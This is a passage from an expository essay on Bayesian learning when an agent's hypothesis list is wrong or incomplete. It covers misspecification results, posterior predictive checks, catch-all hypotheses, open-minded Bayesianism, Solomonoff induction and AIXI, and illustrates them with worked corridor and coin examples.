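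Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved an early result of this kind. Under certain conditions, the probability ends up on a set of hypotheses that Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains that, for independent observations from one distribution, these are the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. The agent's initial probabilities then make no difference to the outcome, except by determining which hypotheses are included.

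Suppose a coin is fair and an agent's only hypotheses are that the probability of heads is 0.3 or 0.6. Using natural logarithms, the divergences are

D(0.3) = ½ ln(0.5/0.3) + ½ ln(0.5/0.7) ≈ 0.087

D(0.6) = ½ ln(0.5/0.6) + ½ ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020

so 0.6 is nearer. If the agent starts with equal probabilities and sees 50 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favor of 0.6 are (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ / (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 790 to 1. As the tosses continue, the agent becomes as certain as one likes that a fair coin is biased towards heads.

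If the hypotheses are instead 0.4 and 0.6, they are equally near the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the odds are 1.5 raised to the number of heads minus the number of tails. That difference is a random walk with no drift, which moves ever further from zero but always returns. After 100 tosses it is typically about 10 in either direction, which gives odds of 58 to 1. After 10,000 tosses it is typically about 100, and the odds are more than 10¹⁷ to 1. The agent is nearly certain of one false hypothesis most of the time, but it switches between the two infinitely often. Berk's paper also contains an example in which the posterior never converges.

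Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extend the theorem to much richer sets of hypotheses and give conditions that determine how fast the probability concentrates. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) extends it, under additional assumptions, to observations that depend on one another, such as an agent's successive signals on a single walk.

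In the corridor, the failure rate that brings the four-place model closest to the truth is almost exactly 1/2, so the flexible agent ends up there. Gelman and Shalizi warn in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) that the hypothesis nearest to the truth may give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and need not even make the best predictions. More data generally does not help. Jewson contrasts this in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) with a poorly chosen prior, whose influence fades as observations accumulate. Jewson also notes that the intervals an agent calculates for its estimates no longer contain the target as often as they should, so the agent can be wrong about how uncertain to be.

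A probability of 0.99 is hard to interpret when every hypothesis on the list is false. Jewson reviews an interpretation that does not require any of them to be true. The posterior is the distribution over hypotheses that minimizes the sum of two quantities: how badly the hypotheses fit the data on average, and the distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior. An agent can accept this as a sensible compromise without believing any of its hypotheses. But the divergence is infinite for any distribution that gives probability to something the prior excluded, so the agent is still confined to its original list.

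Even convergence to the nearest hypothesis can fail for a long time, or perhaps forever. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a simple curve-fitting problem. About half the data points had a random horizontal position between −1 and 1 and a height that was pure noise around zero. The rest lay exactly at (0, 0). The hypotheses were polynomials of increasing degree, all of which wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. A flat line at zero was still the best hypothesis by several measures, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it belonged to the simplest class, which had a substantial prior probability. Yet with 100 points, the Bayesian fit was a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In their main experiments, which used many separate input variables instead of powers of one variable, the posterior moved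 to increasingly complex hypotheses as the data increased.

The extra points should have made the problem easier, since they lay exactly on the right line. Grünwald and van Ommen attribute the failure to the agent's predicting with a mixture of its hypotheses. A mixture of many wiggly curves can imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single hypothesis on the list can do. The mixture therefore scores well on the logarithm of probability, the measure conditioning uses to weigh hypotheses, even though the average curve is poor. They showed this by simulation, not proof, although Grünwald and Langford had earlier proved a similar result for a more artificial problem. In the simulations with a single complex model, the agent did eventually recover, but it needed vastly more data than it would have with a correct model.

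Their remedy is to weaken the evidence by raising each likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate. The new probability of a hypothesis H is then proportional to P(H) · P(E | H)^η. With η = 1 this is ordinary conditioning, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the polynomial example, their method set η ≈ 0.4 based on the data, and the predictions became good again. The remedy helps an agent make better use of a flawed list but does not extend it, since a hypothesis with prior probability zero still gets zero whatever η is.

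These results all concern an agent that only observes, but an agent that acts also influences what it will observe next. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) finds that, in this case, which hypothesis is nearest to the truth can depend on the action. For example, an agent might have two false hypotheses, one that predicts well when it goes left and another that predicts well when it goes right. If believing the first makes it go right and believing the second makes it go left, its actions keep producing evidence against whichever hypothesis it currently favors.

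Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent smaller than its world cannot expect realizability, and they list what it can lose without it. Its posterior can oscillate forever, as with the coins at 0.4 and 0.6. Its probabilities may be badly calibrated, so that events it considers 27% likely happen almost every time. Its estimates of averages can be arbitrarily bad, its estimates of hidden quantities such as the failure rate may be poor, and it may misidentify causes. If its prior is broad enough, there is still a limit on how much worse it predicts than any hypothesis on its list, but this guarantee does not cover missing hypotheses.

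### Noticing that the list is wrong

An agent that only conditions cannot discover that the truth lies outside its set of hypotheses. Gelman and Shalizi describe such an agent as certain that one of its hypotheses is the exact and complete truth. Under mild conditions, it is therefore also certain that it will converge to the truth, and it gives probability zero to any sequence of data on which it would not. Actual statisticians are better off because they don't believe their models and can check them.

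The method that Gelman and Shalizi recommend is the posterior predictive check. The statistician fits the model to the data, uses the fitted model to simulate many artificial data sets of the same size, and compares them with the real one. The comparison can be a graph, which they prefer, or a number T that summarizes some feature of the data. For a number, the statistician calculates

Pr( T(simulated data) ≥ T(real data) | real data )

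and if this probability is very small, the model would hardly ever produce data like those observed.

For the agent in the corridor, a natural choice of T is the number of walks out of 20 that end with "neither end". With the failure rate fixed at 0.1, the four-place model predicts about 5.4, and the agent has seen 20. The probability of a result that extreme is the same 4 × 10⁻¹² as before. The choice of T matters because a tiny probability for the complete data is not alarming by itself. Any specific long record is improbable, and even a typical series of 20 signals from the four-place model has a probability of roughly 7 × 10⁻⁶. The observed series counts against the model because all 20 results depart from it in the same direction.

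A wrong model takes more data to detect the more freely it can be adjusted to fit its failures, so the error is harder to detect for the agent with the adjustable failure rate. Whatever value f takes, the probability of "neither end" on all 20 walks is at most 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. That is still low enough to be suspicious, but it is about a billion times higher than the probability for the rigid agent.

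Gelman and Shalizi give a real case from research on American voting. Gelman and colleagues first fitted a model in which some states were more Republican than others, but income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data against the fitted curves showed that the assumption about income was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that the gap between rich and poor voters was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated a probability that either model was true. After the 2008 election, the improved model failed another check, and they expanded it again.

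A check like this can reject a model even when no alternative is available. Gelman and Shalizi compare it to physics around 1900, when anomalies such as the orbit of Mercury and the photoelectric effect showed that Newtonian physics was in serious trouble, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it. But a failed check only indicates where the model goes wrong, and someone still has to think of a better one. Passing a check shows only that the data are unsurprising in the respect that T measures. If the corridor agent had recorded only how often it saw "left end", both corridors would have passed.

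Some programs also generate new possibilities automatically. *BALAR* (Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox, 2026) describes one that questions a user to resolve an ambiguous request, such as a patient's complaint of headaches. A language model first proposes several dimensions along which the cases might differ, such as whether the headaches are acute, chronic or episodic. Each state combines one value from each dimension. The program then repeatedly asks the question with the highest expected information gain and updates its probabilities by Bayes' theorem.

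The program's rule for expanding the list uses entropy, which measures how widely an agent has spread its probability. Eight equally probable states have an entropy of 3 bits. To be 90% sure of one of them, the program must reduce entropy to about 0.75 bits, a drop of about 2.25. Suppose the best remaining question is expected to remove 0.3 bits and there is time for five more questions. Together they are expected to remove at most about 1.5 bits, which is not enough, so in the default setting the program prompts the language model for a new dimension. It combines every existing state with each value of that dimension, assigns probabilities to the resulting states, and writes new questions about them.

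On 140 medical cases, the program chose the right diagnosis 67.9% of the time with this step and 58.6% without it, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points on each figure. The comparison probably overstates the value of the new states, because turning off the step also stopped the program from writing new questions.

The entropy rule detects unresolved uncertainty, not poor fit. The corridor agent that gives probability 0.9 to place 3 has little uncertainty left, so such a rule would be unlikely to prompt it to look for a fifth place. A predictive check is better suited to an agent that is confident but wrong. Because each new dimension splits the existing states, the program can only refine its list, and if all the original states are false, their subdivisions are false too.

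### Whether the checks are Bayesian

Gelman and Shalizi call their method the "non-Bayesian checking of Bayesian models". Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that such checks are necessary, because a posterior shows only which of the available parameter values are less bad than the others. But Kruschke argues that one can make these checks without leaving Bayesianism.

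One way to support Kruschke's position is to treat a check as an informal comparison with a broader model. A statistician struck by 20 identical results presumably has some idea that another model could explain them better. Once the statistician writes down that model, they can use Bayes' theorem to compare the two, and the check becomes ordinary conditioning on a larger list of models. This argument seems right for the voting example, where the better model was a modest generalization of the old one. It is less convincing for physics in 1900, when physicists could tell that something was wrong but could not have written down the theory that would replace theirs.

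The dispute is partly about what to call Bayesian. The agent computes the probability of 4 × 10⁻¹² from its own model by ordinary probability theory. But conditioning can't take it from "this was very improbable" to "my list is incomplete", because the second statement is not an event in the agent's algebra. The agent needs a separate rule, such as looking for new hypotheses whenever a check gives a probability below some threshold. A designer with a longer list than the agent's can defend such a rule on Bayesian grounds, but the agent itself has to interrupt conditioning to follow the rule.

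In the LessWrong post *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo regards Bayesianism as a special case of good reasoning. It applies when people have already constructed all the relevant hypotheses, exactly one of them is exactly true, and only the choice between them remains. Ngo argues that almost all the work of science lies in constructing models, on which Bayesianism offers almost no guidance. One bit of evidence rules out half the possibilities, so if every physicist with a doctorate in fundamental physics had contributed a single bit towards unifying quantum theory and general relativity, the problem would have been solved many times over. Ngo would prefer to judge whole models by how close they come to the truth, but admits having no precise definition of degrees of truth.

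The first commenter on the post grants that Bayesianism offers little or no guidance on solving these problems, but denies that it is an obstacle. The commenter holds that a proposition has a probability only within some model, that a realistic agent's model is large and complicated, and that the Bayesian framework is a useful language for describing such a model. The commenter also doubts that degrees of truth would help anyone build better models.

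Both sides therefore accept that the rules of probability do not produce new hypotheses. The reply persuasively defends using Bayesian methods once a model exists, and Ngo's argument does not show that a scientist should stop conditioning at that stage. But the reply does not help an agent whose model cannot express the proposition it needs. In Ngo's example of the physicists, a bit of evidence halves the list of theories, but repeated halving cannot produce a theory that is not on the list.

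## Whether a "something else" possibility solves the problem

An agent that cannot think of the missing theory could still reserve some probability for it. The agent assigns this probability to the proposition "none of the possibilities I have spelled out is true", which philosophers call a catch-all. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (Sterkenburg and de Heide, 2021) traces the idea to Savage and to the philosopher Abner Shimony, who introduced the term in 1970. Shimony wanted scientists to reason about the hypotheses they seriously propose and let the catch-all stand for the rest. When someone states a new theory, the agent moves some probability from the catch-all to that theory, a step that John Earman called shaving off.

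If this works, an agent never needs to expand its list, because it can always refine the "something else" entry.

### Splitting a catch-all of 0.2

Suppose the corridor agent gives its four-place model a probability of 0.8 and "something else" 0.2. Someone then suggests that the corridor has five places. The agent moves 0.15 from "something else" to the new model, leaving 0.05. As before, each move fails with probability 0.1, and a walk is three attempts to move right, starting from the left end.

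| Hypothesis | Before the split | After the split | Chance of "neither end" after one walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| four places | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.270 |
| five places | not listed | 0.15 | 0.999 |
| something else | 0.2 | 0.05 | x (unknown) |

The agent takes one walk and sees "neither end". By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of the five-place model is

0.15 × 0.999 / (0.8 × 0.270 + 0.15 × 0.999 + 0.05 × x)

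Since x is between 0 and 1, the result is between 36% and 41%. After 20 walks that all end this way, the four-place model has almost no probability left, and the five-place model has between 75% and nearly 100%, depending on how probable the 20 signals were if neither model is true. This agent still does much better than the one with no reserve, which could never have raised the five-place model above zero.

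### What "something else" predicts

The usual objection is that nothing determines x or the 0.2. The philosopher Richard Bradley asks on what basis we could choose a probability for possibilities we know nothing about. Wesley Salmon wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true.

Romanovskiy argues that scientists judge a theory's plausibility before testing it, partly by features such as simplicity and scope, and that they need to know what the theory claims to do so. Patrick Maher suggested that we can still have opinions about "the next theory to be formulated", and can bet on its truth without knowing its content. Romanovskiy doubts that anyone has a settled betting price for the seventh theory from now, and points out that a probability for the catch-all would have to cover every future theory.

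The likelihood is sometimes easy to find. In an example from Sherrilyn Roush, the hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant and the evidence is a positive test. The alternative is that Mary is not pregnant, and the chance of a positive result in that case is the test's false-positive rate. But if the hypothesis is the Standard Model of particle physics and the evidence is a rare decay in the Large Hadron Collider, the alternative consists mostly of theories that nobody has stated, so there is no error rate to look up. Michael Strevens mentions the idea of using the average likelihood of the known theories but quickly dismisses it. New theories often matter because they predict something very different from the old ones.

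The likelihood the agent assigns to the catch-all can decide the outcome. Suppose the agent has seen its 20 signals but has not yet thought of a fifth place, so it has only the four-place model at 0.8 and the "something else" catch-all at 0.2. If it assumes that the catch-all gives "neither end" a chance of 1/2 on each walk, the evidence favors the catch-all by about 56,000 to 1. With a chance of 1/3, which treats the three possible signals as equally likely, the odds are about 17 to 1 in favor of the catch-all. With a chance of 1/5, they are about 1,600 to 1 in favor of the four-place model. The agent has no good reason to prefer any of these figures.

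### De Canson's defence

De Canson thinks the objection fails and sets it out as an argument with three premises:

1. Catch-all propositions are unintelligible, because nobody can specify their content.
2. If a proposition is unintelligible, nobody can determine how probable it is.
3. We should reject any approach that relies on such propositions.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and de Canson gives two counterexamples in which someone knows something about a proposition without knowing its content. If the friend who gave you the wrapped book loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor a collection of poems, even if you can't say what else it might be. Likewise, a physicist who knows how many successful theories have been abandoned has good reason to think that the true theory is one nobody has formulated.

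The first premise is also hard to state precisely. If understanding a proposition means being able to list every case in which it is true, we don't understand "the book is a novel". If it means recognising a case when we see one, we do understand "the book is something else". Someone with no training in physics may understand "supersymmetry" no better than "some other theory", though only the second looks like a catch-all.

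As for the third premise, de Canson argues that many ordinary propositions are just as hard to weigh. You may know what novels and poems are but have no idea which your friend would choose. Difficulty also comes in degrees, so a ban on hard cases would need a cut-off, and any strict cut-off would rule out much of what Bayesians want to model.

These replies show that a catch-all can have a reasonable prior, but they are less convincing about its likelihood, which was Salmon's worry. The history of abandoned theories may justify giving a high probability to "some unknown theory is true", but a physicist can't use that history to work out how probable a particular collider result is on that theory. The layperson's trouble with supersymmetry is different. Romanovskiy notes that somebody knows what an established theory claims, so a layperson can ask. Nobody can work out what an unstated theory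 predicts until someone states it.

Even the argument from history applies only to some cases. Romanovskiy accepts it for high-level theories about the nature of matter, but sees no comparable basis for putting a figure on "something else" when historians ask whether syphilis came to Europe from the Americas.

### Whether the rules require a catch-all

De Canson also argues that a Bayesian must include a catch-all. The events that have probabilities form a Boolean algebra, so an agent that has a probability for A must also have one for "not A". Someone who entertains "novel or poems" must therefore entertain "neither a novel nor poems", whether or not they expect to think of short stories later. On this view, nothing in the formalism distinguishes "something else" from an ordinary negation such as "it will not rain".

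The argument depends on what the whole space represents. De Canson takes it to be the necessary proposition, which is true however the world turns out. The book might be something other than a novel or poems, so "novel or poems" can't be the whole space. But Shimony, Bradley and others let the space represent only what the agent is currently considering. The algebra built from "novel" and "poems" alone then has four events: novel, poems, novel or poems, and the impossible event. It obeys all the Boolean rules, and "neither" is the impossible event, with probability zero.

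De Canson acknowledges that this second reading is possible and presents the argument as a defence of the orthodox one. The Boolean rules therefore require a catch-all only for someone who already accepts the orthodox reading. Replying to an earlier argument by de Canson, Romanovskiy defends the second, narrower reading, arguing that people often assume for the time being that their list is complete without having concluded that it is.

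Another argument for including a catch-all is about betting. Strevens points out that if the probabilities of your listed theories sum to 1, you are committed to betting at terrible odds that no plausible new theory will turn up. Romanovskiy replies that being offered such a bet makes you think of the possibility, and you can then refuse. This seems right, and it limits the argument to people who have already wondered whether their list is complete. Scientists usually have, so it probably applies to them.

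### What decides the split

Even if all awareness growth is refinement, splitting the catch-all is not conditioning, because the agent had not observed anything when it moved 0.15 to the five-place model. As with any refinement, the probability rules require only that the two parts add up to the old 0.2, so a split into 0.001 and 0.199 would have been just as coherent. Romanovskiy makes the general point that turning every case into a refinement does not solve the problem without a further rule for revising probabilities.

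The agent's earlier commitments limit the split if it had already chosen a likelihood for the catch-all. That likelihood must equal the average of the likelihoods of the parts, weighted by their shares. Suppose the agent had decided that "something else" gives "neither end" a chance of 1/3 on one walk. The five-place model gives that outcome a chance of 0.999, so the model can receive at most about a third of the catch-all's probability, or 0.067. An agent that finds the model more plausible than that must conclude that 1/3 was a mistake. It would then be correcting an old probability because it had thought of a new model, which conditioning does not allow.

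Nothing in the program of de Blanc's agent could correspond to an implicit probability for the five-place corridor. This is a problem for a defender who might reply, along the lines of Mahtani's account of the second tenant, that the agent had such a probability all along, as part of the 0.2.

### Open-minded Bayesianism

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, try to build the split between learning within a fixed set of possibilities and changing the set into a theory of learning they call open-minded Bayesianism. They offer several versions. In the "vocal" version, the agent carries the prior and likelihood of the catch-all ("something else") through every calculation as symbols without values. In the "silent" version, the agent states only probabilities that assume the truth is on its current list. It can give a new hypothesis any probability and scales down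 the others to make room.

A hybrid version works as follows:

1. The agent gives each listed hypothesis a prior, on the assumption that one of them is true. It also sets aside a prior τ for the catch-all.
2. As evidence comes in, it conditions within the list and ignores the catch-all.
3. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent goes back to its original priors, takes an amount p from τ for the newcomer, and leaves τ − p in the catch-all.
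4. It rescales the priors on the longer list to sum to 1. Then it conditions on all the evidence so far, using the probability that the new hypothesis gives to that evidence.

A hypothesis introduced late gets its prior from the probability reserved for the catch-all, and its own content determines its likelihood. The agent compares only stated hypotheses, so it never needs to know what the catch-all predicts.

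Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. If the restaurant breaks the hygiene rules, each dish has a 0.2 chance of testing positive, and if it follows them, the chance is 0.01. All five dishes test positive. With equal priors, the violation hypothesis is now (0.2/0.01)⁵ = 3.2 million times as probable as the other. But even if the restaurant breaks the rules, the probability of five positives is only 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. The inspector therefore thinks of a third hypothesis, that the test kit is contaminated and every test will be positive. Under this hypothesis, the probability of five positives is 1. If it has the same prior as the violation hypothesis, it ends up 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as that hypothesis.

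A new hypothesis can have the same prior as the original ones only if the catch-all holds enough probability. If the catch-all has 0.2, the two original hypotheses have 0.4 each, so contamination cannot match them. If the inspector gives contamination 0.15 of that 0.2, contamination still ends up about 1,170 times as probable as a violation. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid the restriction by leaving the catch-all's prior, τ, without a definite value, but Sterkenburg and de Heide object that it is then unclear whether the catch-all limits the agent at all.

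The method answers two of Earman's complaints. Earman worried that repeated shaving would leave later theories with priors too small to compete. If each new theory takes half of what remains of 0.2, the tenth gets about 0.0002. But if contamination were the inspector's tenth new theory, it would end up about one and a half times as probable as a violation. Earman also noted that a new theory can drastically lower the probability of its rivals, as special relativity did with the theories of Lorentz and Abraham, whereas shaving takes probability only from the catch-all. In the hybrid version, the rivals lose probability in step 4, when the agent reconsiders the old evidence.

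The catch-all probably isn't responsible for this, since Romanovskiy reports that Bradley gets a similar result for the inspector without one. In Bradley's treatment, the inspector thinks of contamination after the second dish and uses only the last three dishes as evidence, which makes contamination 20 times as probable as a violation. Bradley also uses different priors, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

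Open-minded Bayesianism also needs more than conditioning to change the list of possibilities. It adds a second kind of update, which keeps the ratios among the old priors, as the rule called Reverse Bayesianism requires. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that the probabilities such an agent holds at different times need not come from conditioning any single prior.

### Losing the truth after finding it

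Under realizability, an ordinary Bayesian's predictions of the next observation converge to the true chances with probability 1. In Sterkenburg and de Heide's analysis, an open-minded agent has the same guarantee once someone has proposed the true hypothesis, provided that only finitely many more hypotheses arrive, because the list then eventually stops changing. The guarantee fails if new hypotheses keep arriving forever.

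The silent version fails easily. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times in ten, and the agent's list of hypotheses already includes this one. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis on which the next toss is certain to be tails, and the agent gives each one a probability of 0.2. Even if the agent puts the remaining 0.8 on the true hypothesis, each time it gives tails a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28, when the correct probability is 0.1.

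The hybrid version does not prevent this, even though its new hypotheses must share a limited reserve of probability, because a hypothesis that someone devises after seeing the data can fit them perfectly. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.8 and the catch-all 0.2. After ten tosses, someone proposes a rule on which the exact sequence just observed was certain, the next toss has a 0.9 chance of heads, and all later tosses are fair. The agent gives the rule a prior of 0.1. The past tosses have probability 1 under the rule and 1/1,024 under the fair-coin hypothesis, so the agent becomes 99% confident in the rule and gives heads a probability of about 0.9 on the next toss.

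Later someone proposes another rule, fitted to the longer sequence. It gets half the first rule's prior, but its perfect fit makes up for that if enough tosses have passed. In the simplest form of Sterkenburg and de Heide's example, the wait between new rules needs to grow by only about one toss each time. The agent's predictions then never settle at 1/2, although the true hypothesis has been on its list almost from the start.

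The example is extreme, because the agent has to keep accepting new hypotheses indefinitely, even when its current ones work well. Sterkenburg and de Heide acknowledge that scientists normally look for a new hypothesis only when the old ones fit badly, and they leave the rule for accepting one to later work. But people usually devise hypotheses after seeing the data, so the danger of overfitting is common. This danger is nearly the reverse of Earman's first complaint, since here the new hypotheses get too much probability.

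### Ignoring the old evidence

Sterkenburg and de Heide repair the hybrid version by changing the likelihood assigned to a new hypothesis. Their "forward-looking" agent treats the hypothesis as if it had predicted the past data exactly as well as the agent did. The old evidence therefore doesn't change the hypothesis's probability, which starts at its rescaled prior. In the coin example, the first rule would start at 0.1/0.9, or about 11%, instead of 99%, and the agent would assign heads a probability of 0.54.

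They prove that with this change and a limited reserve, the agent's predictions of the next observation again converge to the true chances with probability 1, once someone has proposed the true hypothesis. They suspect that its predictions about the whole future also converge, but have not proved it.

The repair denies some hypotheses the credit they deserve for explaining old evidence. If the inspector reasons this way and gives contamination a prior of 0.15, its probability is only 16% after the five positive dishes, because those results no longer count in its favor. Two more positive dishes raise it to 82%. An inspector can easily test more dishes, but physicists in 1915 could not quickly find another anomaly like Mercury's orbit. On the other hand, the inspector thought of contamination because of the five results, and some philosophers would say that using them again as evidence counts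 them twice. The forward-looking rule keeps hypotheses tailored to the data from gaining support from it, but it also withholds that support from hypotheses that explain the data well.

### What "something else" is worth

An agent that acts also needs a utility for the catch-all. If it gives the four-place model 0.8 and "something else" 0.2, the expected utility of an act a is

0.8 × U(a | four places) + 0.2 × U(a | something else)

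and the goal "stand at the right end of the four-place corridor" does not supply the last term.

Bradley, quoted by Romanovskiy, takes our attitudes to reflect only the "relative plausibility and desirability of the prospects that we are aware of". An agent that follows this view could leave out the last term. It would then choose as if every act were equally good whenever something else is true, because adding the same term to every act's value doesn't change how the acts rank.

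Whether that is safe depends on the stakes. Suppose the agent is equally unsure whether it is at place 2 or place 3. Under the four-place model, moving right reaches the right end only if the agent is at place 3 and the move succeeds, so its expected utility is 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.45. Moving left has an expected utility of 0, so moving right leads by 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1, the catch-all can shift the comparison by at most 0.2, and moving right is still the better act. But if "something else" might include a drop to the right of the corridor with a utility of −10, the shift could be 2 or more. The agent would need some idea of how bad the unlisted possibilities could be and which acts would lead to them.

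Suppose the agent assigns a utility of 0.3 to "something else", regardless of how it acts, and later splits off the five-place corridor. If the new states inherit the old utility, as they can in any refinement, all five places have a utility of 0.3. The goal is then defined everywhere in the new corridor but gives the agent no reason to prefer one end to the other. To do better, the agent has to decide which of the five places corresponds to the right end it originally wanted, and it would have faced the same decision without a catch-all.

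## Whether listing every ontology in advance solves the problem

A catch-all reserves some probability for theories nobody has stated. A more ambitious proposal is to list every theory at the start, so the agent never has to extend the list. Ray Solomonoff described such a list in 1964. He treated a theory as a computer program that predicts observations, and his list contained all possible programs. If a computer can calculate the true physics, some program on the list matches it, whatever entities that physics involves.

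### Every program, weighted by length

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, presents the scheme as a prediction game. Each turn, the environment sends the agent one bit, a 0 or a 1, and beforehand the agent has to give a probability that the bit will be 1. The environment can be any Turing machine, which is an idealized computer running some program. The prior probability of a program h depends only on its length ℓ(h) in bits, in some fixed programming language:

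π(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h))

The Solomonoff prior halves a program's weight for every extra bit, so a program of 10 bits gets 1/1,024 and one of 13 bits gets 1/8,192. It therefore favors simple explanations. The language must be one in which no program is the beginning of another, which keeps the total weight from exceeding 1.

The agent learns by conditioning. After each bit, it removes the programs that would have produced a different bit, or none, and rescales the weights of the rest. The list may include programs that calculate probabilities instead of definite bits, which changes the weights by no more than a constant factor. No real computer can run this scheme, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next bit. The scheme is a standard for what learning from a complete list would achieve.

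*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows how a common kind of prior can rule out a hypothesis by accident. Suppose a statistician wants to know what fraction of ravens are black and spreads probability evenly over all fractions from 0 to 1. Every exact fraction, including 1, then has probability zero, so no number of black ravens can make "all ravens are black" probable. In Solomonoff's scheme, "always black" is a short program with a positive prior probability. If that probability is 1 in 1,000 and the rest is spread evenly as before, it rises to about 50% after 1,000 black ravens and about 91% after 10,000.

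### How much the agent can lose

Log loss is the usual measure of a prediction's quality. If the agent assigned probability p to what happened, its loss is −ln p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero.

Let x be a whole sequence of observations, and let h(x) be the probability that hypothesis h gives it. The agent's own probability for x is an average over everything on its list:

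ξ(x) = Σ π(h′) · h′(x)

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, and ξ(x) ≥ π(h) · h(x) for every h. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

−ln ξ(x) ≤ −ln h(x) + ln(1/π(h))

The probability of a sequence is the product of the successive predictions, so −ln ξ(x) is the agent's total loss over the sequence and −ln h(x) is the total loss of h. The agent's total loss therefore exceeds that of any hypothesis h by at most ln(1/π(h)), however long the sequence is. If an agent gives the five-place corridor a prior of one in a million, its total loss is at most ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8, more than that of an agent that was sure of the corridor from the start. Under the Solomonoff prior, the limit is about 0.69 per bit of program length.

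The derivation doesn't require h to be true. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that the scheme doesn't require the world to be computable, only that every rival predictor be computable. This matters because nobody knows whether any hypothesis on the list is true. Soares notes that current particle physics seems computable to any finite precision, but that the world looked Newtonian to earlier scientists. If physics turns out to be uncomputable, the agent's total loss will still exceed that of any given program by no more than a fixed amount.

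Even a list of all programs has to be written in some language. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) illustrates the problem with the philosophers' invented word "grue", which means green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen", which means the reverse. In a language with these as its basic words, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than "all emeralds are green", so it gets the higher prior. The effect is limited because a program can include a translator from one language to the other. If the translator takes 500 bits, the change of language makes a one-off addition of at most about 347 to the loss limit, although early predictions can be very poor.

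### From classical to quantum physics by conditioning

In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field. A classical physicist would expect the atoms to be small magnets pointing in random directions, and so to spread out on the screen beyond the field. Instead they landed in two separate bands, as quantum theory predicts.

Suppose an agent watches an idealized version in which the screen has four strips of equal width. A classical program assigns each strip a probability of 1/4. A quantum program assigns 1/2 to each outer strip and 0 to each inner strip. The classical program is 1,000 bits long and the quantum program is 1,200, so the prior odds are 2²⁰⁰ to 1, or about 10⁶⁰ to 1, in favor of the classical program.

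Every atom lands in an outer strip, and each one doubles the odds in favor of the quantum program. After 200 atoms the two programs are equally probable. After 220, the quantum program is about a million times as probable as the classical one. The agent has gone from classical to quantum physics only by conditioning on the same list of possibilities. It has therefore learned a fact, even though this change looked like the clearest case of replacement.

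Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, argues that Solomonoff's scheme also avoids the problems of new theories and old evidence. The scheme gives the program for general relativity a weight before anyone thinks of the theory, and this weight would have grown as astronomers recorded Mercury's orbit. By 1915, the scheme would already have included the theory and counted the orbital data as evidence for it.

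This is a good answer for an agent that has already considered every program, but it would have been less useful to the physicists of 1915, who had not. They could have used the new theory's length to estimate what its prior should have been, but they still had to think of the theory and revise their probabilities by some step other than conditioning.

### Two programs for one corridor

The loss bound applies to predictions of observations. An agent with a goal about the world also has to judge what a program represents, and programs that make the same predictions can have very different internal structures.

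One program for the five-place corridor might store the agent's position as the number of steps from the left end, and another as the number of steps from the right end. Both give the same signals for every series of moves, so no evidence could favor one over the other. A programmer who has seen only the first program might write the goal "stand at the right end" as "utility 1 when the stored number is 4, and 0 otherwise". The first program stores 4 at the right end and 0 at the left end, and the second does the reverse. If the programs have equal weight, both ends have an expected utility of 1/2, and the agent has no preference between them.

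The agent's beliefs about the corridor are perfect, and its goal has a value in both programs. But the utility function reads a number that means something different in each program. If the list includes every possible program, most of them won't store such a number. A complete list therefore accommodates changes of belief but doesn't specify how to define a goal across the programs.

### Paying the agent in observations

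All the programs do share their inputs and outputs, so one solution is to define the goal there. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealized agent that extends Solomonoff's scheme from prediction to action, does this. At each step k it sends the environment an action aₖ and gets back an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing as

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

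The last sum covers every program q that, given the actions a₁ … aₘ, outputs exactly that series of observations and rewards. AIXI multiplies the combined weight of these programs by the total reward from now until the final step m. It then works backwards from step m to the present, averaging over what the environment might send and picking the best action at each step.

The loss bound covers AIXI's predictions. The support for its actions is weaker because, according to Demski and Garrabrant, all existing results about how well it acts assume realizability. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a mathematical treatment of a separate difficulty, AIXI's place in its own world.

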